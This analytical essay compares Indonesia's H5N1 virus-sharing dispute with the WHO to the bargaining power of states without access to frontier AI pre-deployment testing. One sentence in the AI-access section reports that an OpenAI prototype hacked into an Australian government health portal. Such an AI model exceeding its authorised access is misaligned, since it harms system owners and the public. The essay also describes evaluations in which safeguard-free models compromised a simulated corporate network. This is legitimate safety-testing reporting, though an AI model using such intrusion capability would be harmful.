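# Indonesia's virus-sharing dispute and the bargaining power of states excluded from frontier AI testing

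## How influenza viruses were shared and who tests frontier AI models

Indonesia's virus-sharing dispute with the World Health Organization (WHO) was over samples of H5N1, a strain of avian influenza that can infect people. In 2006 and 2007, health officials feared that H5N1 would cause the next pandemic. Indonesia stopped sending its samples to the WHO in late 2006 because companies elsewhere turned such samples into vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Negotiations ended in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which WHO member states tie the sharing of pandemic influenza viruses to benefits such as vaccines.

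Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have since raised another access problem. A few governments test these models for dangerous capabilities before release. Most cannot, although a model that helps attackers break into computers threatens them as much as anyone else. Some of the excluded governments control data, markets or forms of cooperation that AI developers want, so the Indonesian case might interest them. Whether they could follow Indonesia's example depends on how virus sharing and AI testing work.

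### From a patient to a vaccine

Influenza viruses change constantly because copying errors alter the proteins on their surface. The immune system learns to recognise those proteins, so a vaccine against one year's virus may work poorly against the next year's. To keep vaccines up to date, laboratories need viruses from people who are ill now. H5N1 gave laboratories another reason to collect current viruses. It spread mainly among birds and seldom between people, but Garrett and Fidler (2007), in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, warned that mutations could change that, and that the world needed to check each new virus for them. By September 2007 the virus had circulated in 60 countries, whereas only 17 had had outbreaks at the end of 2005.

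The samples travelled through the WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance Network (GISN), which dates from 1952. Suppose a hospital in 2005 admits a patient with a high fever who has handled sick chickens. A doctor swabs the patient's throat and sends the swab to the national influenza centre, a laboratory chosen by the country's health ministry. Staff there test for influenza and identify the type. They record most ordinary seasonal cases in the national statistics and send those samples no further. They ship a selection of the seasonal samples, and anything unusual, on dry ice to a WHO collaborating centre abroad, one of a handful of laboratories equipped to study viruses in depth. The centres for human influenza were then in Atlanta, London, Melbourne and Tokyo.

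Scientists at the collaborating centre read the virus's genes and measure whether antibodies against existing vaccine strains still block it. A WHO committee compares the results from all the centres and recommends the strains that vaccines should contain. A laboratory in the network then prepares a candidate vaccine virus, a modified version that is safer to handle and grows well in hens' eggs, where manufacturers produce most influenza vaccine. For H5N1, scientists took the genes for the two main surface proteins from the patient's virus, removed the short stretch that makes the virus so lethal to poultry, and combined the result with genes from an old laboratory strain. Manufacturers then grew the candidate virus in bulk, inactivated it and bottled the vaccine. The process took months, so a delay in sending the sample also delayed the vaccine.

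No contract governed this virus sharing. In *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, the legal scholar Fidler (2008) pointed out that the GISN had no basis in treaty law, so no treaty obliged countries to send it samples. He also doubted that custom had created such a duty, since states had shared viruses for decades with little or no reference to international law. The network relied on a norm of open exchange among scientists, which kept it quick and cheap but gave a country supplying a virus no agreed claim on anything that resulted from it.

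Garrett and Fidler estimate that manufacturers typically made 250 to 300 million doses of vaccine a year, fewer than one for every twenty people then alive. Most went to people in developed countries. This inequality was familiar from ordinary winters, but it would have been far more dangerous in a pandemic, because manufacturers could not quickly expand production and the countries that had supplied the viruses would have had little chance of buying the vaccine.

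### What a pre-deployment evaluation is

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. Developers run these evaluations themselves and also invite private organisations and government institutes to run them.

Outside testers normally work with a model over a connection, while its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) stay on the developer's computers. The version they test may differ from the one the public later gets. Developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). With safeguards in place, a refusal to help with a break-in would show testers that the refusal works, but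 not what the model could do for someone who got round it. Testers therefore measure the underlying capability on one version and attack the safeguards on another.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a good example in December 2026. Its staff had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a foothold on the network and one objective, to obtain the credentials of the chief administrator account in the research division. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) has the results: both models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. (GPT-6 Astra had been on release since September, so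 the example illustrates how testers work better than when they do it.)

The report's caveats are reasons for caution in applying its results to real companies. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human team was defending the network. They had also disabled some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a faulty router setting gave the models an easier way in than intended. AISI nonetheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because the models behaved in ways its staff had not seen before and probably had abilities that the test did not bring out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, advised British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

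Besides publishing reports, testers tell the developer what they found, so that it can fix weaknesses before launch, and they brief their own government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. The developer decides what to do about them. NIST describes the result of American testing as "voluntary product improvements".

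Some private evaluators may get closer access to frontier models than governments do. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the evaluation, the evaluators receive source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Nothing published about the government institutes suggests that they routinely get as much access.

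### Which governments have access

Two governments clearly had evaluation access, meaning permission to test unreleased models and report on their risks, in late 2026.

The United States tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with CAISI since 2024, under memoranda that the two sides have since updated. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the arrangement as voluntary. Testing remained voluntary under a later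 executive order, in which President Trump asked developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

The United Kingdom's position is weaker because it has no major developer of its own. AISI has tested models since 2023 under voluntary agreements and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, has no legal power to make a company share one. In September 2026 it learned that its access also depended on the US government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI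 models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The hold lasted 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the first report of the reversal, and on 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he named one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) credits the outcome to close work with Washington and Narayan's own lobbying. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". So even the best-placed foreign tester needs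 the consent of both the developer and the developer's home government.

There is less evidence for countries other than these two. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes resembling AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan, but a country can have a testing institute without having unreleased models to test. South Korea perhaps comes closest to an exception. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that the country's institute has evaluated domestic and foreign models since it opened in November 2024, and that in June 2026 it decided to start publishing the results, which it had previously kept private. In the same month, South Korea became the fourth country to form a security partnership with OpenAI, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). Neither step establishes that Korean testers see foreign models before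 release.

The newest agreements and plans add no country to the list. Canada and Britain renewed a partnership between their institutes on 13 October 2026. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to share information on frontier risks and to explore coordinated evaluations, which may give Canada more access to British findings without giving it models of its own to test. Australia announced on 10 November that it would make independent evaluation of frontier models mandatory, under a new regulator. The plan is not yet law, and "independent" evaluation need not be done by the government. Australia had a particular grievance against OpenAI, whose prototype had hacked into a government health statistics portal in June. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI first told the government in September,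 in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day.

The European Union is a borderline case. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself and to fine companies that refuse it access. But this power is meant for models already on the European market, and does not give the Commission a regular role in testing before release.

An excluded state is one whose government has no evaluation access to frontier models built abroad. The term covers wealthy US allies that have institutes and trained staff, as well as the far larger number of countries that have neither. It fits China awkwardly, because Beijing has no known access to unreleased American models but can grant or refuse access to models built by China's own developers. Since developers and governments do not always publish their agreements, one or two states may also have more access than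 they have announced. Excluded states can still get some information about tests. Anyone in Jakarta, for example, could read about the Zero Energy test in the local press the next day. But an excluded government cannot choose the test, run it on systems like its own, or learn the result before the model is released.

Many of these states have use access, which is permission to use a model, for example to find flaws in their own software. This differs from evaluation access, which is permission to test an unreleased model and report on its risks. Most of the access that governments won in 2026 was use access, mostly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security holes that the company at first let only about 50 partners, mostly American firms, work with it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) reported that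 in June Anthropic extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to join. South Korea's internet security agency joined through the programme, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. The Japanese government and several banks also obtained access, and Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* quoted the minister in charge of cybersecurity calling it "a significant step forward that the door opened". India sought access as well. Use access let participants repair their own systems with Mythos but gave them no say in whether the next model was safe to release.

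The influenza network needed virus samples from Indonesia whenever a patient fell ill there. AI developers can train, test and release a model without asking most governments for anything so specific. Can a state excluded from AI testing still withhold something developers need, as Indonesia withheld its viruses?

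## What Indonesia withheld and why it gave bargaining power

Indonesia shared its H5N1 viruses with the WHO for more than a year before it stopped. The virus reached Indonesian poultry in 2003, and the first human cases followed in July 2005. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia labors tackle infections* (2008) gives 20 cases and 13 deaths for 2005, then 55 cases and 45 deaths for 2006, though other counts differ by a case or so. Rourke's *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data* (2020) reports that the share of patients who died rose from 63 to 80 per cent, so the virus might have been growing deadlier. Rourke also reports that in 18 per cent of cases it was unclear whether the patient had been near sick or dead poultry, so the virus might have begun to pass between people.

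These fears made Indonesian viruses valuable abroad. In the same months the Indonesian government was learning how little it would get for them.

### Why Indonesia stopped sharing

Indonesia's grievance began in 2005, when its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, managed to find money for the antiviral Tamiflu to treat the first H5N1 patients. She could not buy any because rich countries without a single human case were stockpiling it. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) takes this account from her memoir, which says Australia and Thailand helped her from their own stocks. In the National Academies' *The Development of the PIP Framework* (2019), Makarim Wibisono, a professor at the Indonesian Defense University, recalls that Supari led a delegation to the WHO to request a stockpile of vaccine. By his account, officials said the WHO had no process for supplying countries directly and sent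 her to Tamiflu's manufacturer, which quoted a wait of two years.

In 2006 an Australian journalist told Supari that a company in Australia was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Nobody had asked Indonesia, although the WHO had promised in its 2005 guidance that viruses would not leave its network of laboratories without permission from the country of origin. According to Fidler, the WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of the shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Companies offered Indonesia the new vaccines at commercial prices, which the government said it could not afford for more than 220 million people.

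Supari announced the halt in December 2006, though Irwin, in *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy*, dates it to January 2007. She cited a 1992 treaty on biological diversity to claim what critics later called viral sovereignty, the idea that a state has the right to control any virus isolated on its territory. By February 2007, when the international press picked up the story, Indonesia was also negotiating with Baxter International, an American drug company. According to *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization* (Fidler, 2007), the government wanted intellectual property rights over its samples and access to any vaccine Baxter made from them. Baxter was another possible customer for the viruses that Indonesia was refusing to give the WHO.

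Other countries had withheld viruses before Indonesia did, and Rourke gives several examples. In 2004, Japanese scientists complained of delays in getting influenza samples from South Korea. A year later, the journal *Nature* reported that Asian countries with H5N1 were not sharing human samples, which Vietnam and the WHO denied. China withheld viruses for a time in 2006. These governments often objected that foreign scientists took the credit for research on their samples. Indonesia made the same complaint, but it also had an outbreak that the world was watching, and it said publicly what it wanted in return.

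### Four years of negotiation

For a few weeks the two sides seemed close to a settlement. On 16 February 2007 Indonesia and the WHO issued a joint statement in which Indonesia agreed that "responsible, free and rapid sharing" of influenza viruses was necessary and said it would resume sharing them. The WHO supported Indonesia's talks with drug companies and agreed to work on ways of distributing pandemic vaccine fairly, including contracts for the transfer of viruses. But they had not agreed on a date. David Heymann, who represented the WHO, hoped for samples within a week or two. Supari said sharing would restart only when the new mechanism was in place.

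That same month, by her own account, she turned down a separate WHO offer of a laboratory upgrade and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. Elbe quotes her explanation that Indonesia should not depend on charity when it owned "something precious to give". She wanted a general rule that gave any country supplying viruses a right to a share of the benefits.

The two sides met again in Jakarta at the end of March. CIDRAP News' *WHO, Indonesia reach accord on virus sharing* (2007) reported that Supari announced Indonesia would immediately resume sharing viruses, and that the WHO promised not to pass them to commercial vaccine makers without the source country's permission. Heymann also conceded part of Indonesia's argument, explaining in UN News' *Indonesia, UN reach accord on bird flu virus samples and vaccine access* that the WHO had designed its sharing practices for seasonal vaccine, which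 sold mainly in developed countries, and that H5N1 vaccines were "a totally different issue".

Ministers from more than 30 countries then adopted the Jakarta Declaration. They asked the WHO to convene meetings and secure commitments to share viruses and information more openly and to give developing countries access to pandemic vaccines. Twelve of the countries attending had avian influenza, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that backed Indonesia. The declaration was only a request, but it let Indonesia present its complaint as one that many governments shared.

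In March the United States and Japan also agreed to provide $18 million to help Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Thailand and Vietnam build vaccine factories and a stockpile. (Irwin reports that the WHO awarded $18 million to the same six countries in April, which is probably the same money.) An equal split would have given Indonesia $3 million. Fidler judged that the offer did not change the stand-off.

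The March accord did not bring many viruses either. The National Academies date the resumption of sharing to that month, but Irwin counts only three samples after the meeting. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all WHO member states, took up the dispute in May. It considered an American proposal on how to share viruses and a proposal from developing countries, led by Indonesia, on access to vaccines. Gerhardsen (2007), in *WHO moves closer to guidelines on avian flu sharing access*, reported that delegates agreed on principles after six days of closed drafting sessions but put off deciding the actual terms.

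The resolution, adopted on 23 May, consists mostly of requests to the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan. Member states asked her to set up an international stockpile of H5N1 vaccine, work out how countries could get pandemic vaccine at affordable prices, and commission a report on patents. A working group with four members from each of the WHO's six regions would draft standard terms for sharing viruses. Almost all of this was still to be done, but Indonesia immediately gained recognition, in the preamble, of states' sovereign right over their biological resources.

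The working group met in Singapore that summer and failed to agree. Heymann accused Indonesia of "putting the whole world at risk", according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples*, and an Indonesian health ministry official answered that full cooperation would have to wait for a fair mechanism. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September, as Garrett and Fidler note, but the dispute remained unresolved. Governments met again in Geneva in November and still failed to agree. Indonesian officials nevertheless took comfort from an acknowledgement that there had been a "breakdown of trust" in the system, according to their published account, cited in CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*.

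As of May 2008, Indonesia was still refusing to send samples but had said it would publish the genetic sequences of its viruses. It chose GISAID, a new online database whose users agree to consult the supplier of a sequence before they publish or seek patents on work that uses it. In 2009 Indonesia sent the network no samples at all, not even of H1N1, the influenza virus that caused that year's pandemic. By then negotiators had settled most of a draft agreement, but they spent two more years on intellectual property and the contracts that would govern sample transfers. The World Health Assembly adopted the PIP Framework in May 2011.

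### What Indonesia had gained by 2011

Indonesia did more to change the rules than to improve its own vaccine supply. It had a share of the $18 million, and the WHO had started work on a stockpile and a system for tracking where each sample went. Under the framework, companies that receive pandemic influenza viruses from the network sign contracts to provide something in return. Every WHO member had now accepted a text that included states' sovereign rights over their viruses, which the network had never acknowledged before 2007.

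Indonesia gained little at first. Irwin's chronology runs to the spring of 2010 and includes no delivery of H5N1 vaccine to Indonesia. The WHO might have supplied some in 2007, if Supari's memoir is right about its offer, but she refused it. The agreement was still a draft when a pandemic came in 2009. If H5N1 had caused that pandemic, Indonesia would have had no contract entitling it to any vaccine.

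The framework's benefits also went to every member of the WHO. Thailand, Brazil and India, which spoke up for Indonesia but did not formally stop sharing, got the same rights without the criticism. A state that imitates Indonesia by withholding something to win a general rule would therefore bear all the drawbacks of withholding itself but share the benefits with others.

Indonesia may not deserve all the credit for the framework. Anne Huvos, who managed it for the WHO, traces the idea to 2003, when officials already feared an avian influenza pandemic, and describes developing countries' loss of trust as the spark. Fidler also observes that experts had recognised the need for wider access to influenza vaccine before the dispute. But governments negotiated an agreement only after Indonesia's refusal.

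### Five conditions for leverage

Leverage here means the power to obtain a concession by being able to withhold something the other side needs. Indonesia's experience suggests that a state has it under five conditions:

- The other side needs the thing.
- The state controls it.
- No substitute exists.
- Withholding costs the state less than it hopes to gain.
- The other side can grant what the state asks.

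Indonesia met some of these better than others.

There is good evidence that Western governments needed Indonesia's viruses. They were under pressure to protect their populations, and until people fell ill in their own countries, they depended on viruses from places where people already had. By 2007 Indonesia had recorded more deaths from the virus than any other country. Supari wrote in her memoir that she was "happy" to learn that the Indonesian strain was more virulent than others, because it meant "bargaining power!" But a writer in The Jakarta Post (2008) argued that geographical data and serological data (measurements of antibodies in blood) made the Indonesian virus an unlikely basis for a pandemic vaccine.

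Vaccine makers also had some Indonesian virus already. Edward Hammond, who wrote about the dispute for the campaign group GRAIN and sided with Indonesia, points out that the network had selected a virus from the 2005 outbreak for use in vaccines. Indonesia could withhold only the viruses from 2007 onward. Old samples gradually lose their value as the virus changes, so a state that controls a steady supply of new ones can bargain repeatedly. A state with a single finished object to offer has nothing left to withhold after handing it over.

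Keeping the viruses in Indonesia took continual work. The US Navy had run a medical laboratory in Jakarta, NAMRU-2, for decades, and Supari suspected it of taking viruses out of the country. Indonesia banned its work in 2008. Before leaving office, Supari also told Indonesian laboratories to stop accepting foreign donations. Elbe supposes that she was worried about samples leaking abroad, since even one steady leak would have ruined her bargaining position. It is hard to see another reason for a health minister to take such an interest in a foreign navy's laboratory.

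No available substitute was as good as a fresh Indonesian sample. Vietnam was still sending H5N1 viruses, and China sent some in June 2007, but scientists could not use these to track how the virus was changing in Indonesia. Hammond describes a US military network that collected influenza viruses in dozens of countries and in 2006 passed less than two per cent of them to the WHO. He also expected companies to rely less and less on physical samples, because the two genes that matter most for vaccines are short (about 1,750 and 1,350 nucleotides) and a laboratory could synthesise them from a published sequence. Indonesia itself shared sequences through GISAID, but scientists have only a limited ability to predict a virus's evolution from sequences alone.

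Withholding the viruses hurt Indonesia less than it appeared to. The government did not expect to receive any vaccine, so it sacrificed little by delaying one. It did give up foreign laboratories' analysis of its newest viruses. Critics also called its conduct "morally reprehensible" and a form of "moral blackmail", and some of Supari's own officials complained that the quarrel kept the ministry from more important work. The main danger was that a pandemic would begin in Indonesia during the dispute, because Indonesians would then have been among the first to suffer from the lack of warning.

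Indonesia's counterpart, the WHO, most clearly lacked the ability to grant the request. It ran the network but made no vaccine. Companies in a handful of rich countries made it, and those countries' governments could buy it first or stop its export. A 2009 consultancy report that Elbe cites estimated that manufacturers could produce 2.5 billion doses in the first year of an H5N1 pandemic and would take four years to meet world demand. The WHO could therefore quickly promise to ask permission before passing on a virus, but a guaranteed share of vaccine needed the consent of governments and companies that Indonesia was not directly bargaining with.

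### A simple model

Two inequalities show how these conditions work together. Call whoever can grant or refuse the state's request the gatekeeper. Let L be the gatekeeper's loss if it has to do without the thing, s the chance that it finds a substitute, and c the cost of conceding. By refusing, it can expect to lose (1 − s) × L. It therefore concedes if

(1 − s) × L > c

The state has its own calculation to make. Let G be what it gains if the gatekeeper gives in, p the chance of that happening, and w the state's own loss from withholding. The threat is credible if

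p × G > w

If p × G is smaller than w, the gatekeeper can simply wait, since the state would do better to share.

The gatekeeper's need determines L. Poor control and rival suppliers both increase s, because it makes little difference to a vaccine maker whether a virus leaks out of Jakarta or comes from Hanoi. If the gatekeeper cannot grant the request at all, c is in effect infinite and no threat will work. The value of p depends on all of these, as far as the state can judge them from outside.

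Suppose a state that withholds its viruses could ask for either a laboratory and a supply of vaccine for itself, which would cost the gatekeeper 10, or new rules that benefit every country, which would cost it 70. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Situation | L | s | Expected loss from refusing | Laboratory and vaccine (c = 10) | New rules (c = 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
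| Viruses secure, fear high | 100 | 0.2 | 80 | Concedes | Concedes |
| Viruses leak | 100 | 0.6 | 40 | Concedes | Refuses |
| Fear subsides | 50 | 0.2 | 40 | Concedes | Refuses |

Suppose that the new rules would be worth 80 to the state, that it gives itself a 30 per cent chance of winning them, and that it would lose 8 by withholding. Its expected gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24, which exceeds the loss by 16, so its threat to withhold is credible. If the laboratory and vaccine are worth only 12, it has reason to reject them and keep withholding. If the viruses then leak and its chance of success drops to 5 per cent, the expected gain falls to 4. The threat is no longer credible, because the state would lose more by withholding than it could expect to gain.

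This fits the events of 2007 fairly well. The WHO offered Supari the small concession within two months of the halt, but she held out for the large one, which took until 2011. Holding out was risky because, in the model, some changes in L or s would defeat a large demand but not a small one.

Its main weakness is that it treats the gatekeeper as a single actor. In the real dispute, whole populations would have suffered from the missing viruses, while drug companies and the governments of rich countries would have borne much of the cost of conceding. Those who would pay for a concession but not suffer without it will resist it, even when its total benefits exceed its total costs.

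### Zika and MERS

Brazil's experience in 2016 is a good test of how substitute samples affect a country's bargaining power. On 1 February, the WHO declared an international emergency over Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that seemed to cause abnormally small heads in newborns. Days later, news outlets reported that Brazil, at the centre of the outbreak, was not sharing samples. A new biodiversity law had taken effect there in November, and the president of a state-run research institute said that sending material abroad would be a crime until the government had implemented the law. American and European scientists used viruses from earlier outbreaks or secretly obtained Brazilian ones.

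Then Zika reached Puerto Rico, a US territory, so the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could easily get the virus there. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* (Horsington, Abbeloos and colleagues, 2023) describes negotiating terms with Brazil as redundant from that point. In the model, s had risen almost to one, and when s equals one the gatekeeper loses nothing by refusing, however large L is. The case is weaker evidence about threats, since Rourke describes confusion over a new law and no particular demand from Brazil.

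Indonesia could have lost its leverage in the same way. It had leverage because H5N1 did not yet spread between people and so many of the human cases were Indonesian. If the feared pandemic had begun, every country would soon have had patients and samples of its own. The 2009 H1N1 pandemic supports this, since Indonesia withheld those viruses too and there is no sign that anyone offered it anything for them.

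Saudi Arabia lost control of a new virus before it knew the virus existed. In 2012 Mohammed Ali Zaki, an Egyptian microbiologist at a hospital in Jeddah, could not identify the cause of a patient's pneumonia. He sent a specimen to Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, apparently without the Saudi health ministry's consent. Virologists there isolated a new coronavirus, now called MERS, and sequenced its genome. Within days of announcing the discovery, Zaki and the Dutch team applied for a patent on the sequence.

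The Saudi government protested that this violated its sovereignty, and Chan publicly took its side in May 2013. Rourke quotes a commentator who thought any Saudi claim was "essentially moot" because the Dutch already had the genome. That goes a little too far, since a specimen from one patient could not show how the virus was changing, and researchers wanted more specimens. Horsington and colleagues hold that the dispute prevented sample sharing and held up research on drugs and vaccines, which implies that Saudi Arabia still had something worth withholding. It is hard to see what Saudi Arabia obtained beyond Chan's support.

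### Fear, domestic politics and allies

The five conditions describe Indonesia's bargaining position. Scholars disagree about which forces created it and which of them brought about the agreement.

Elbe attributes Indonesia's bargaining power mainly to fear of a pandemic. Western governments had come to treat H5N1 as a threat to national security. In 2005 two American senators, one of them Barack Obama, warned in *The New York Times* that avian influenza could kill millions and destabilise South-East Asia. Governments pledged $2.7 billion for preparations. In Elbe's account, this alarm set off the rush for medicines that left poor countries at the back of the queue, but it also gave Indonesia's viruses the value that Supari then exploited.

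The timing fits his explanation better at the start of the dispute than at the end. He finds that alarm peaked in 2005 and 2006, and Indonesia stopped sharing viruses in December 2006. But he also finds that the sense of threat was starting to fade in 2008. Indonesian cases were falling too, to 42 in 2007 and about 22 in 2008 up to mid-December, according to The Jakarta Post. If fear had been the whole explanation, rich governments should have lost interest in a bargain just as they were settling its details.

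Other explanations focus on domestic politics. Hameiri (2014), in *Avian influenza, 'viral sovereignty', and the politics of health security in Indonesia*, argues that Supari used the claim of sovereignty in a political struggle within Indonesia. 2008 interviews with Indonesian officials, summarised by Elbe, support this. Some officials thought she was distracting the public from other failures, and others pointed out that standing up to the West was popular, particularly with nationalist and Islamist parties. Wibisono also recalls that a cluster of cases in Sumatra had led journalists and politicians to doubt whether her ministry could contain the virus.

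Domestic politics would help explain why Indonesia alone formally refused to share when other countries had the same complaint. If defying the WHO made Supari popular, she gained something from withholding even if the WHO never gave in, which made her threat more credible. But her popularity gave foreign governments no reason to make concessions. Her motives also cannot explain why Indonesian officials kept to the same position after she left office in 2009. *Norm Conflicts in Global Health* (Jakob, 2020) gives more weight to a growing frustration with inequality. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih, Isfandari and colleagues, 2008), in which officials defended the policy, likewise presents it as a matter of sovereignty and fairness, although officials would be unlikely to mention party politics.

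Support from other developing states probably explains more about the outcome than the struggle Hameiri describes. Indonesia had some of that support early. In January 2007 a Thai representative told the WHO's executive board that "when the pandemic occurs, they survive and we die", and said that Thailand would share viruses on condition that every country had an equal chance of getting vaccine. By May 2008 Indonesia had the backing of the Non-Aligned Movement, then a group of 112 developing countries. The World Health Assembly works by consensus, so rich governments could not impose an agreement over these countries' objections.

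John Lange, who took part in the talks for the United States, recalls senior officials worrying that more countries would stop sharing. In the model, this possibility made L much larger than the value of Indonesia's own viruses. It also gave the United States more to lose by conceding. Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, was willing to discuss both vaccine supply and virus sharing but refused to link them formally, because he expected that doing so would lead to "no end to the demands". The risk that other countries would copy Indonesia therefore gave Washington reasons both to settle and to resist, which may partly explain why the talks took four years.

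No other country joined the refusal, and Elbe rightly warns against drawing general lessons from a single case. Still, the negotiations went on even though by 2009 the fear was fading, Supari was leaving office and Indonesia's samples had lost some of their value. In those last years, the governments that had never stopped sharing probably did more to keep the negotiations going than Indonesia did by withholding viruses.

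## Whether a state has the right to withhold

Governments negotiated for four years without deciding whether Indonesia had the right to withhold its viruses. Fidler suspected that neither side wanted a definite answer, because ambiguous law left both free to bargain. Whether withholding is legal would still matter to a state excluded from frontier AI testing, because other governments can more easily justify punishing a refusal that breaks the law. A doubtful legal claim therefore makes withholding riskier.

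### Indonesia's legal argument

Indonesia relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, the 1992 treaty that Supari cited. Its argument had three premises:

- Viruses are genetic resources.
- Under Article 15 of the convention, a state decides who gets access to genetic resources on its territory, and on what terms.
- No other treaty obliged Indonesia to share its viruses.

Anyone who wanted Indonesian viruses therefore needed Indonesia's consent and had to offer something in return.

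Whether viruses are genetic resources depends on how much weight one gives to the convention's wording. The convention defines genetic material as material "of plant, animal, microbial or other origin" that contains "functional units of heredity", and a genetic resource as any such material of actual or potential value. On that wording, H5N1 would qualify, because it has genes and vaccine makers wanted it.

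Fidler objected that this ignores the convention's purpose. Governments wrote it partly to help developing countries conserve their plants and animals, and to stop foreign companies from profiting from resources that local people had cultivated and protected. Indonesia was trying to get rid of H5N1, which had invaded the country. The convention's members treated avian influenza as a threat to biodiversity and stressed the need for surveillance.

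Rourke replies that viruses are "unequivocally" genetic resources under the definition. In 1995, however, the convention's members reaffirmed that human genetic resources fall outside the treaty, although these fit the definition too. They made no such exception for viruses, which helps Rourke, but their decision shows that fitting the definition does not guarantee coverage. Zhang, Matsui and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders*, add that the status of influenza viruses contained in human tissue was unclear, and Indonesia's samples came from patients. Rourke still has the better argument about the text. She and Fidler are closer on policy, since she considers case-by-case bargaining far too slow for viruses that keep changing.

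Article 15 itself is clearer. It requires the "prior informed consent" of the country providing the resource, on terms both sides accept, before others can have access. Indonesian law already required a contract for sending biological material abroad. Officials said they had exempted the WHO's network, so in their view the halt only withdrew a voluntary exemption.

In 2010 the convention's members added the Nagoya Protocol, which sets out procedures for consent and benefit-sharing. It came too late to help Indonesia in 2007 but would help a country in the same position today. Members must pay "due regard" to health emergencies, and Rourke takes this to mean that they must still bargain but should do it faster. Geng and Yu (2026), in *Navigating the policy landscape*, found that 93 of the UN's 193 members have enforceable access rules that cover pathogens. Nearly half the world's governments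 therefore now have in their own law something like the position Indonesia took in 2007, which was unusual at the time.

Indonesia could refuse to share its viruses without relying on the convention. A state controls what is on its territory unless it has accepted some limit, and Fidler found no treaty or custom that clearly required Indonesia to supply the network. The WHO itself had sometimes behaved as if viruses belonged to their country of origin. Rourke recounts that when Taiwanese epidemiologists asked the WHO for Chinese samples of the SARS virus in 2003, it had samples but reportedly told them to ask Beijing. Indonesia needed the convention mainly to claim a share of the vaccine, because sovereignty alone entitles a state to keep a virus but not to receive anything for it.

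### The International Health Regulations

The premise that no other treaty obliged Indonesia to share became harder to defend during the dispute. In 2005 the WHO's members had revised the International Health Regulations, a treaty on reporting and responding to outbreaks. The 1969 version did not cover influenza. The revision took effect on 15 June 2007, about six months after Indonesia stopped sharing. Fidler notes that Indonesia had not rejected the revision by the deadline, so even before June it had a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

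The revised regulations require states to give the WHO "public health information" about any event that might become an international emergency. The United States held that this information included virus samples. Its delegation told the World Health Assembly in May 2007 that withholding them "will violate the legal obligations we have all agreed to undertake". Chan took a similar view. Supporters of this reading argued that a treaty meant to protect global health could not reasonably allow a country to report a dangerous virus and then keep it from everyone else. They could also cite a 2006 resolution that urged members to send "relevant biological materials" to the WHO's collaborating centres. According to Fidler, this reading requires countries to share samples only for surveillance, so they could still bargain over vaccines.

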